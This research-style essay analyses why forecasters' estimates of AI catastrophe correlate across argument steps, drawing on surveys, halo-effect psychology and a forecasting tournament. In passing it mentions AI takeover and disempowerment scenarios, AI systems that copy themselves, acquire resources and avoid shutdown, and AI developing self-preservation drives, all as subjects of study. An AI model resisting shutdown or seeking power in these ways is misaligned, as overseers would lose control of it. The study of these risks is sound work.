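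These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Here an existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left people alive and prosperous would not count, though it very well might in Carlsmith's argument.

The two groups gave almost the same estimates on the question closest to Carlsmith's first step, which was whether powerful AI would exist by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. Powerful AI here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Disagreement about whether AI would reach that level this century therefore explains almost none of the gap between the groups' final estimates, which differed by a factor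 of more than 150.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four longer-term questions on which the groups did differ: how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing every human will remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the dangers. The concerned group had the more worrying expectation on each, which is the pattern Heninger suspected. But because the project did not ask people to estimate Carlsmith's steps, we can't tell from it how closely the four answers were correlated within either group.

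One possible driver of all four is how fast the world changes. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that it usually changes slowly. If so, vastly superhuman AI is further away, there is more time to notice dangerous goals, and society has longer to react. The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, particularly the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. On that view, people may lose everything very soon after AI becomes much more capable than they are.

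The participants' dates support this. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Their estimates of harm over the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several bad outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, or very low human well-being. If the concerned participants were just gloomier about AI, we'd expect a large gap over a thousand years as well. But the thousand-year question also covers milder harms, which some sceptics may have found much more plausible than extinction, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

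Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help anyone forecast. This difference could affect every step estimate at once, even though it isn't a belief about AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to calling it a difference in worldview. Until we know whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on other subjects, the reader wrote, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that they need long arguments because they expect a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. The institute lists two questions for future research: whether concerned participants trust long arguments on other subjects, and whether professional training or personality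 explains the difference.

### Why did the short-term questions explain so little?

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the final outcome. The organisers mainly wanted questions that could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, knowing the answer should shrink their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of 5.35%.

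A crux that closes only 5% of a disagreement is compatible with the disagreement coming entirely from one belief, if nothing observable by 2030 is strong evidence about that belief. Whether people can control a superhuman system, for example, is hard to find out before one exists. In the model, Clara and Dan are 36 points apart on the probability of both steps. Suppose they run a test whose result is positive 60% of the time if H holds and 40% of the time if it doesn't. They both change their minds in the same direction and end up about 35 points apart, which closes less than 3% of the gap. If the test were instead positive 90% of the time when H holds and 10% when it doesn't, the gap would fall to about 17 points.

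The participants said they would change their estimates in response to evidence. For at least half of each group, the answer to some question would be at least 5 to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe happens. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a question of roughly that value. A sceptic at 1% might think some event 20% likely, and expect to rise to about 3.4% if it happened and fall to about 0.4% if it didn't. A concerned participant at 25% might have a different question that could lower their estimate to about 6%. Changes of that size are hard to explain if the estimates express only a fixed feeling about AI.

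A single belief about causes can't easily explain why the groups chose different questions. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Clara and Dan would both choose the same test, because they disagree about one thing and agree about what would count as evidence for it. The real participants seem to have been uncertain about different parts of the argument. Several beliefs about causes could explain that, but if those beliefs are independent, there is less reason for the same person to be pessimistic about every step.

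We also don't know how much the cruxes would have explained together. The institute notes that it didn't ask how they were correlated, although a world in which METR finds power-seeking in AI systems is more likely to be one in which those systems can write and deploy other AI. Learning several answers might change people's estimates much more than learning any one of them, or hardly any more if the answers all gave the same information.

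### Other evidence about what divides people

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find where public arguments about AI diverge, without recruiting participants. In a version revised in September 2026, they used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that often covers science and technology. The models split each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and searched pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments for incompatible claims. They then classified each disagreement as a root or as one that would disappear if the two people settled a root.

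On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. Of the root disagreements, 40.1% were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts, and 11.1% about values. Facts were by far the most common kind of premise, so guests mostly accepted each other's account of the current situation and disagreed about what would follow.

Clara and Dan accept the same causal links, unlike the podcast guests, who often disagreed about them. If people disagree about each link separately, their estimates for different steps need not be correlated.

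One of the study's comparisons looks very much like a case of a shared driver. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks people exaggerate its dangers, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence, disagreed on seven points. One was whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. If they agreed on that, four of the other disagreements would disappear. The remaining two were whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is any guide when there may be no second chance.

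Across all the pairs, the models counted 19,499 disagreements on existential risk and classified 12,761 as roots, an average of about 1.7 per pair. The remaining third or so followed from some other disagreement. By this measure, shared beliefs explain some of the agreement between a person's views, but most disagreements don't follow from another one. However, language models judged which disagreements would disappear if another were resolved. Most of the guests also never spoke to each other, and people can settle disagreements in conversation that look irreconcilable in a transcript.

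Koçak and colleagues note that they analyse stated reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. A guest with a strong general impression of AI would still answer a question about it with forecasts and claims about causes, because that is how people explain their views about the future. So the study can show that people have such beliefs available, but not that those beliefs came before the general impression.

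In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

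Experts' beliefs about whether AI will have goals of its own could plausibly influence their other answers, since a system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off. Whether experts agreed that some AI systems may deserve moral concern for their own sake had little connection with whether they agreed with the other statements, so they did not have a single attitude to AI that decided all their answers. But that statement isn't about whether things will go well or badly, so this result is little evidence for or against general gloom.

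The clusters are also looser than their two labels suggest. Field's diagram shows only the most strongly correlated statements. In the full results, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The experts rated their agreement with statements rather than estimating probabilities, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

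Experts who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it is equally plausible that worried people seek it out. Field also had each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Their opinions barely changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect years of it might have. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, in which Field also took part, so they may have learned both the vocabulary and the worry from the same colleagues.

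### Borrowed opinions

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a change of mind in someone they trust as a sign of surprising new information. They also say that people may simply be deferring to their social or intellectual circle, and that their work hasn't yet distinguished between the two explanations.

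Deference can create a correlation between unrelated steps. If a hundred people each take all their step estimates from one of two well-known writers, the correlation across those people will be exactly 1 or −1 for any two steps on which the writers differ, even if each writer considered every step separately. If one writer happens to give higher estimates for every step, the survey will show a hundred consistently pessimistic or optimistic people, though it contains only the two writers' opinions.

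Carlsmith had a similar idea when Soares asked what might connect the steps. He suggested three candidates: a fast or concentrated rise in AI's abilities, the general incompetence of civilisation, and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is one of the most prominent and most pessimistic writers on the subject. Carlsmith could see no strong connection in the world itself between how easy alignment is and either when AI arrives or how well society responds, so his best candidates for linking those were questions about whom to believe. He even proposed an argument whose two premises were that advanced AI arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what happens next.

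A forecaster might raise every estimate because one thinker seems reliable. The estimates then share a driver, but the uncertainty is about that person's judgment rather than a fact about AI. This can be quite reasonable. If Yudkowsky has been right about several things that others missed, that is some reason to take him seriously on the rest. But someone may be a good judge of how hard alignment is and a poor judge of governments. In that case, a forecaster who defers to them on both makes a mistake that no evidence about alignment will reveal.

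The reviewers and the concerned participants were well placed to influence one another. Open Philanthropy approached the reviewers, and its staff helped to find the concerned participants, so many of these people probably read the same writers and knew some of the same colleagues. Kokotajlo listed deference among his reasons, arguing that giving even a little weight to the pessimists supports a higher estimate. It is hard to tell how much others relied on deference, because people seldom list the opinions they have absorbed from friends. Deference also can't explain why the writers whom others follow give high, or low, estimates for so many steps themselves.

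## Can one overall impression colour every step?

A forecaster who gives high estimates for every step may have a separate reason for each, or one strong impression of AI may affect them all. Psychologists have studied how a single impression affects many ratings for over a century, mostly in people rating other people.

### Officers and lecturers

*A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (Thorndike, 1920) looked at how American army officers rated the men under them. One officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated with his ratings for physique at 0.51, for leadership at 0.58 and for character at 0.64. For three other raters, ratings of physique correlated on average at 0.31 with those of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

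Thorndike thought these figures "too high and too even". A strong build might have some real connection with leadership, but it is odd that it correlated with intelligence about as closely as with character. He thought flying skill was so specialised that it should correlate with an officer's general merit at no more than about 0.25, yet the average over eight raters was 0.67. He concluded that each rater's general opinion of a man had influenced the ratings of his separate qualities, and he called this a halo. However, the 0.25 was a guess, since he had no independent measure of the true correlation.

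Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that correlations like these can't show that one judgment influenced another. Suppose a football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will be correlated, even if neither judgment affects the other. To demonstrate a halo effect, an experimenter has to change the overall impression while keeping the attributes the same.

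In the experiment, 118 students at the University of Michigan watched a Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a marked accent, answer questions about teaching for about seven minutes. Half saw an interview in which he was friendly and enthusiastic. The other half saw one in which he was cold and distrustful, and said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. All the students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

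The warm version of the instructor scored 5.48 for likability on an eight-point scale, and the cold version scored 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group disliked his accent, compared with nearly all of the cold group. Nisbett and Wilson report test statistics rather than standardised effect sizes, but if the groups were equal in size, the gaps were about 0.87 standard deviations for appearance, 0.75 for mannerisms and 0.70 for accent.

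The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so another 34 students watched the tapes without sound. They rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both interviews. They couldn't hear his accent, so the accent result is slightly less secure than the others.

Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked hadn't noticed the influence, and said that liking or disliking the man had not affected their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A forecaster with a bad overall impression of AI could make the same mistake, believing that the impression came from separate judgments about alignment, incentives and institutions.

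Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to guess at things they know little about, as when they assume that a good-looking stranger is kind. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgment of something they can see for themselves, such as the instructor's appearance. The weak form would be enough to colour forecasters' estimates of every step, because nobody has seen an AI system disempower humanity and forecasters have to guess at much of how it would happen.

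*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports a similar effect in an experiment with students. Those who had heard that a lecturer was warm thought him a more effective teacher, more humorous and less ruthless than did those who had heard that he was cold. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, by Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann, reviews research on consumers' ratings of brands and other objects, so the effect does not seem to be limited to judgements of people.

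### True halo and illusory halo

Some attributes really do go together, so part of the correlation between ratings can be real. Psychologists call this part "true halo" and the part that raters add "illusory halo", a term used by Cooper (1981). Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, describe the correlation in a set of ratings as a combination of the true correlation and the raters' distortions, errors and habits.

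For AI estimates, it is less obvious what the true correlation would be. The closest equivalent is the correlation we would see if every forecaster judged each step on its merits, including any beliefs about shared drivers. Suppose that these considered opinions have a variance of 1 for each step and correlate with each other at t. An overall impression, unrelated to those opinions, then adds the same amount to all of a forecaster's answers, and its variance across forecasters is h. The correlation we observe between two steps is

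r = (t + h) / (1 + h).

The average correlation r among Carlsmith's reviewers was 0.26, which different combinations of t and h could produce. If there is no halo, t is 0.26. If the reviewers' considered opinions are unrelated, h is 0.35. It could also be that t is 0.10 and h is 0.22, or that their considered opinions are negatively related, with t at −0.10 and h at 0.49. More data of the same kind would only measure r more precisely, so we would need to know either t or h from another source.

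Experimenters can control the true correlation between attributes in a laboratory. Murphy and Reynolds did this in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* by showing people sets of videotapes with widely different true correlations. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations in people's ratings, and only extreme differences had a reliable effect. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error in performance ratings*, found no relation between the size of the true correlation and the size of the raters' error. If AI forecasters are anything like these raters, the correlation between their estimates is poor evidence of how closely they would connect the steps on reflection.

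A low correlation doesn't rule out a halo either. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* considers why several studies had found true correlations higher than the observed ones. One explanation is that the raters did have a halo, but their inaccuracy hid it. For example, if t is 0.5, h is 0.2, and each rating also has random error with a variance of 1, the observed correlation is (0.5 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.2 + 1), or about 0.32, which is below the true 0.5 despite the halo. The superforecasters' average correlation of −0.01 could therefore hide a small halo effect, especially as several of them seem to have understood the questions differently.

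Murphy, Jako and Anhalt concluded that researchers cannot separate true from illusory halo in most settings outside the laboratory. They asked applied researchers to stop using measures of halo as outcomes until someone had dealt with the problem. They also questioned whether halo error is common and whether it usually inflates correlations.

Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, think that this verdict is now too sweeping. They took two sets of essays from a German language examination and used a statistical model to look for raters who treat all the scoring criteria as equally demanding when other raters treat some as harder to meet. In one set, the model flagged three of the 12 raters as possible cases of illusory halo. But it didn't fit the scores better than a simpler model without halo in either set, so even those three cases are doubtful.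 The method also needs each rater to score many essays, whereas each AI forecaster scores only one future.

One way to check for the effect of an overall impression is to remove each person's overall rating statistically and see whether any correlation is left. Murphy (1982), in *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo*, objected to a similar proposal for ratings of employees because it assumes that specific ratings should be unrelated to overall performance. Good work on specific tasks is much of what makes somebody a good employee, so removing the overall rating also removes some of the true relation between the specific ratings.

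The standard formula for the correlation between A and B after removing G is

(r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²)).

Suppose that two step estimates correlate at 0.5 only because forecasters disagree about how hard alignment is, and that each correlates with the overall estimate at 0.7. Controlling for the overall estimate leaves a partial correlation of (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02. An analyst who treated the overall estimate as a measure of general impression would wrongly conclude that the whole correlation was a halo effect.

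Adjusting for the overall estimate can also create a negative correlation between step estimates that were unrelated, because the overall estimate is their product. In a chain of two steps, forecasters with the same overall estimate of 10% might give 50% and 20%, or 20% and 50%. Whoever is higher on one step has to be lower on the other. If six step estimates are unrelated and vary equally on a logarithmic scale, holding their product fixed produces a correlation of −0.2 between every pair.

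### Bad news and unrelated risks

A general impression can affect estimates of what AI will do even if it isn't about AI. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Johnson and Tversky (1983) asked students to read a newspaper-style report of one person's death and then estimate how often people die from various causes. The estimates rose for many different risks, and the rise did not depend on how similar a risk was to the one in the story. The researchers had expected a story about a fire, for example, to raise estimates only for fires and perhaps similar dangers.

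They also asked about misfortunes such as bankruptcy and divorce, and those estimates rose too. A depressing story about a run of bad luck, with no mention of death or danger, had nearly the same effect as the stories about deaths, while a cheerful story lowered people's estimates. This suggests that mood changed the readers' answers, because a stranger's bad luck carries no information about how many people die in fires.

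Mood creates a correlation across forecasters only when some are in a darker mood than others. If a grim news report made all of them raise every estimate by the same amount, their estimates would differ from each other exactly as before. Carlsmith says that his overall estimate changes with his mood, so differences in mood could create a correlation. Passing moods should partly cancel out when people work on their estimates over days or weeks, but lasting feelings about AI would not.

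In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) studied feelings about particular technologies. They propose that people often judge how risky or useful something is by how they feel about it, because that takes less effort than weighing the evidence. This shortcut, which they call the affect heuristic, would explain why people in earlier surveys who thought a technology was beneficial usually also thought it was safe. In reality, riskier technologies are probably more beneficial, if anything, since people tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

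To test the idea, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, which the researchers expected would make them rely more on their feelings. The others could take as long as they liked. The correlation across students between an item's perceived risk and its perceived benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. The correlation was significantly negative for 13 items in the hurried group and for two in the other.

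These correlations are more like those between AI step estimates than Thorndike's are, because Finucane and colleagues compared many people's ratings of one thing, whereas Thorndike compared one officer's ratings of many cadets. When Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference was borderline significant even with a one-tailed test. The evidence for an effect of time pressure is therefore stronger for correlations across people, which are the relevant ones here.

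Unlike Carlsmith's questions, this design can also distinguish an overall impression from a habit of giving high numbers. A student with that habit would have rated both risk and benefit highly, which pushes the correlation upwards, so the habit can't explain a negative correlation.

Finucane and colleagues then tried to change people's overall feelings about a technology, such as nuclear power, by giving them information meant to make it more or less attractive. People's judgments of its risks and benefits changed as predicted. Efendic (2021) replicated the study with three technologies and again found that people judged riskier technologies to be less beneficial. But unlike in the original study, stressing that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier.

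### How much could this explain about AI?

None of the surveys that collected the AI estimates tried to change forecasters' overall impression of AI while keeping the facts about each step the same, so none measured a halo effect. Field's experiment with short passages came closest, but the passages contained arguments about AI. We therefore have to judge by analogy whether a halo effect shaped the estimates.

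We can at least calculate how strong a halo would have to be. Suppose that half the forecasters have a hopeful impression of AI and half have a gloomy one, and that their estimates are otherwise unrelated. If the two halves differ by d standard deviations on every step, where the standard deviation is the spread within each half, the correlation between any two steps is

(d² / 4) / (1 + d² / 4).

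The gaps between the students who saw the warm and cold instructor would produce correlations of only about 0.13. The reviewers' average of 0.26 would require a gap of 1.2 standard deviations on every step. A gap that large is conceivable, since people can feel much more strongly about AI than about an instructor they have watched for seven minutes. But the correlation of 0.81 between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment would require a gap of more than four standard deviations, so a halo effect alone explains it poorly. Soares's low opinion of society's competence more plausibly explains why those two estimates rise and fall together.

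The reviewers' correlations also vary widely, from −0.42 to 0.81, whereas half of Thorndike's complaint was that the correlations he saw were too even. If a halo accounted for the whole average of 0.26 and affected every step equally, the reviewers' considered opinions about Timelines and Incentives would have to correlate at about −0.92 to produce the −0.42 in the table. That is hard to believe, although with eleven people the −0.42 may itself be due to chance.

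Perhaps the overall impression doesn't affect Timelines, since many people would welcome the early arrival of powerful AI and a high estimate needn't feel gloomy. The six correlations that don't involve Timelines average 0.44, which would allow a larger halo effect. But they average only 0.15 without Thorstad, and −0.03 among the superforecasters. A halo effect that appears in one small group, and depends largely on one member, can't be a general habit of people who forecast AI.

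General impressions should matter most when the question is vague and the event unfamiliar, as is the case here. Eckes and Jin list three explanations that earlier researchers have proposed for halo errors. A general impression may affect every rating, one conspicuous feature may dominate the others, or the rater may not distinguish properly between the criteria. For AI, the conspicuous feature could be how hard alignment is. A forecaster's belief about that can reasonably affect their estimates for several steps, but it doesn't justify a higher estimate of how strong the commercial incentives are.

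The superforecaster who gave almost the same figure for the last two steps as for the whole chain may have been answering "will this end badly?" each time. But across the group, doubts about what the questions meant did not produce the general correlation that a halo effect would, perhaps because people misread the questions in different ways.

Having time to think probably helps, but the experiments don't show how much. Even the unhurried students in Western Australia spent only about five and a half seconds on each rating, about a second more than the hurried ones. Carlsmith's reviewers read a long report and wrote comments on it. If an extra second can weaken the relation as much as it seems to have, hours of work might remove most of it. But those hours also give people time to find arguments for an impression they already have.

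Written reasons are useful because other people can check them. Wallace's, for example, explain why his estimates for Timelines and High-Impact Failures are so far apart. Reasons are less reassuring when all of a forecaster's estimates lean the same way, because they may have cause and effect backwards, as the reasons given by the students who disliked the cold instructor did.

Experts are also prone to the halo effect. Thorndike's officers were rating men under their own command, and the German examination used trained specialists. But a rater who shows a halo on one occasion may not show it on another. In *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, Murphy and Anhalt (1992) found that people's halo errors on two occasions correlated at only about 0.20 when they rated different behaviour. Someone could therefore let an impression of AI affect their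 estimate of every step without being gloomy about epidemics or elections.

Conditional wording may be the best protection against the influence of an overall impression, if forecasters take the condition seriously. A person who has to suppose that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage can't answer just by recalling how they feel about AI today. Anon 1 was far more pessimistic about Disempowerment than about High-Impact Failures, and so seems to have taken the condition into account. A forecaster who ignores it has only today's impression to go on, and will tend to give similar answers to both questions.

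## Are some forecasters pessimistic about everything?

A bad impression of AI may lead someone to give high estimates for every step to AI catastrophe, but it gives them no reason to expect a nuclear war. If the people who worry most about AI also expect more nuclear wars and worse epidemics than others do, the cause must be broader than their view of AI. It could be a pessimistic temperament, a habit of giving high numbers, or a belief about the world that bears on all these dangers.

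### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of several global disasters. Eighty-nine were superforecasters and 80 were experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. The institute asked everyone about all the main dangers, so it has nuclear experts' views on AI and AI experts' views on epidemics.

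Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then teams that mixed the two, and finally looked at what other teams had written. The institute paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Participants wrote more than five million words, and few changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the risk estimates as highly correlated across topics. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The announcement doesn't include a coefficient, so "highly" could mean 0.4 or 0.8. It also doesn't report separate correlations for experts and superforecasters.

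The group medians show roughly where people differed. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. For the individual dangers, "experts" means specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
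| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction caused by disease | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |

In percentage points, the two groups are furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the organisers say. But the ratios between their extinction estimates are almost the same, about eight for AI and seven for nuclear war. General pessimism could produce this pattern if it multiplied each estimate by a similar amount. The ratio for disease is much larger, but it comes from a survey after the tournament that only seven specialists answered.

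The last row is an exception, because the experts were no gloomier than the superforecasters about events such as asteroid impacts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed this result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Before the tournament, he had thought that experts might be more concerned about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling low probabilities. The agreement about natural causes persuaded him that something else was going on. But asteroids are the danger with the best historical record, so even a generally gloomy expert could have looked up the answer.

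### How a slight leaning can add up

Superforecasters' estimates of Carlsmith's six steps showed no general correlation across steps, but forecasters' estimates for whole disasters were strongly correlated. These findings may be compatible, because a pessimistic tendency too weak to notice in any one step can have a large effect on the product of all six.

Suppose that forecasters estimate the total risk from AI by multiplying six step estimates, and do the same for some other danger. Suppose also that temperament pushes all twelve estimates the same way by the same amount on a logarithmic scale, and that they are otherwise unrelated and equally variable. If temperament makes any two steps correlate at ρ, the logarithms of the two totals correlate at

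6ρ / (1 + 5ρ).

The temperament enters each total six times in the same direction, while a forecaster's separate reasons for each step partly cancel out.

| Correlation between steps | Correlation between total risks |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 |

If temperament explained all of the reviewers' average correlation of 0.26 between steps, their final estimates for unrelated disasters could correlate at 0.68. The superforecasters' average was −0.01, but with a group of 20 the true value could be 0.10, which would still produce a correlation of 0.40 between final estimates. A pessimistic temperament could therefore considerably affect a person's final estimates even if it is hard to detect in the steps.

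This assumes that people build their totals from steps. The tournament asked for the chance of extinction directly, and if someone answers without splitting the question into steps, their temperament might influence the answer only once. In that case, a correlation of 0.5 between estimates for AI and nuclear war would mean that temperament, or whatever else caused the correlation, had a much stronger influence on a single answer.

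### Did recruitment create the correlation?

The institute recruited the experts and superforecasters differently. To find experts, it contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

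Mixing these two groups could therefore have produced some of the correlation, and the earlier formula for hopeful and gloomy forecasters gives an idea of how much. Suppose the experts' estimates are typically eight times the superforecasters' for every danger caused by humans. If one standard deviation within each group is a factor of ten, the groups are 0.9 standard deviations apart and the correlation is 0.17. If one standard deviation is only a factor of three, the correlation is 0.47. So mixing the groups might explain most of the correlation or little of it, depending on how much people within each group disagreed.

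The measured correlation may also be too low because of who took part. Karger says three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks negligible. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. If the least and most worried people stayed away, the participants' views varied less than those of the groups they came from, which usually weakens a correlation.

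### Beliefs that apply to several disasters

Karger suggests that the correlation could come from a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. For example, someone who thinks that regulators are generally bad at their job has reason to worry about engineered viruses as well as AI. Soares similarly argued that the world's response to the coronavirus is a guide to how it would respond to AI.

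People may also disagree about how hard it is to kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's commentary on the results, points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated communities. A forecaster who thinks a few thousand survivors are almost guaranteed will give a low probability to extinction from any cause, but may still be pessimistic about what happens to everyone else.

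Disagreement about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe should divide forecasters much more on extinction than on catastrophe. For all causes together, the experts' median was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. For AI, however, it was six times theirs for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Disagreement about survival therefore seems to account for much of the overall gap but little of the gap over AI. Ratios of medians can mislead, since the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

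The dangers are also connected. An AI system could help someone design a pathogen, or release one itself, and a war between great powers could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Someone who worries about AI for good reasons might therefore give higher estimates for disease and war as well.

Other explanations can account for differences in forecasts about AI but not about other risks. Field found that experts who knew least about AI safety worried least about AI, but ignorance of that subject can't have much effect on estimates of nuclear war. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, guessed that roughly half the disagreement was over how powerful AI will be this century. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before.

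The institute's figures suggest he may be about right. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.38%, but raised it to 1% when asked to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070. On a ratio scale, that is nearly halfway to the experts' 3%, though the experts would presumably have raised their figure too. Doubt that human-level AI will arrive by then therefore seems to explain a good part of the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, but it doesn't explain why people who worry more about AI also worry more about nuclear war.

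### Habits with very small numbers

People have little practice distinguishing a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI, nuclear war and engineered disease are each very unlikely to wipe out humanity. In a survey, one writes 1% for each because that is the smallest number she ordinarily uses, and the other writes 0.01%. The first will look a hundred times more pessimistic about all three risks, even though they hold the same opinion.

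When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered extinction questions in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. A reader of the institute's announcement asked whether the high estimates of AI risk might also be an artefact of the answer format. An employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed, but pointed out that even a thousandth of a millionfold effect would still leave a lot to explain.

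The experts' median estimate for natural causes was 0.004%, or one in 25,000, so at least half of them gave that figure or a lower one and can't have been following a general rule against very small numbers. Some may still have used such numbers only where they had data to justify them, as with asteroids, and fallen back on a familiar 1% or 5% for AI.

### Agreement about the near future

Besides the long-run risks, the tournament included 45 shorter-run questions, and participants had to answer a random selection of them. The organisers compared the third of participants most concerned about AI with the third least concerned. Karger says it was hard to find short-run questions on which the two groups' median answers differed much. The journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), likewise reports that the strongest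 believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

If the worried participants were pessimistic about everything, they should also have expected more bad news in the next few years. But several of the questions about those years had no obviously pessimistic answer. One asked how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. A high figure might frighten someone who fears AI and please someone who invests in it, so a generally pessimistic person would have no reason to predict a high figure rather than a low one.

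Questions about disease are a better test, because more deaths and emergencies are bad news to almost anyone. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters for deaths from pathogens overall, particularly engineered ones. But the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, two of the main ways such deaths could happen. The specialists expected fewer officially declared international health emergencies than the superforecasters did.

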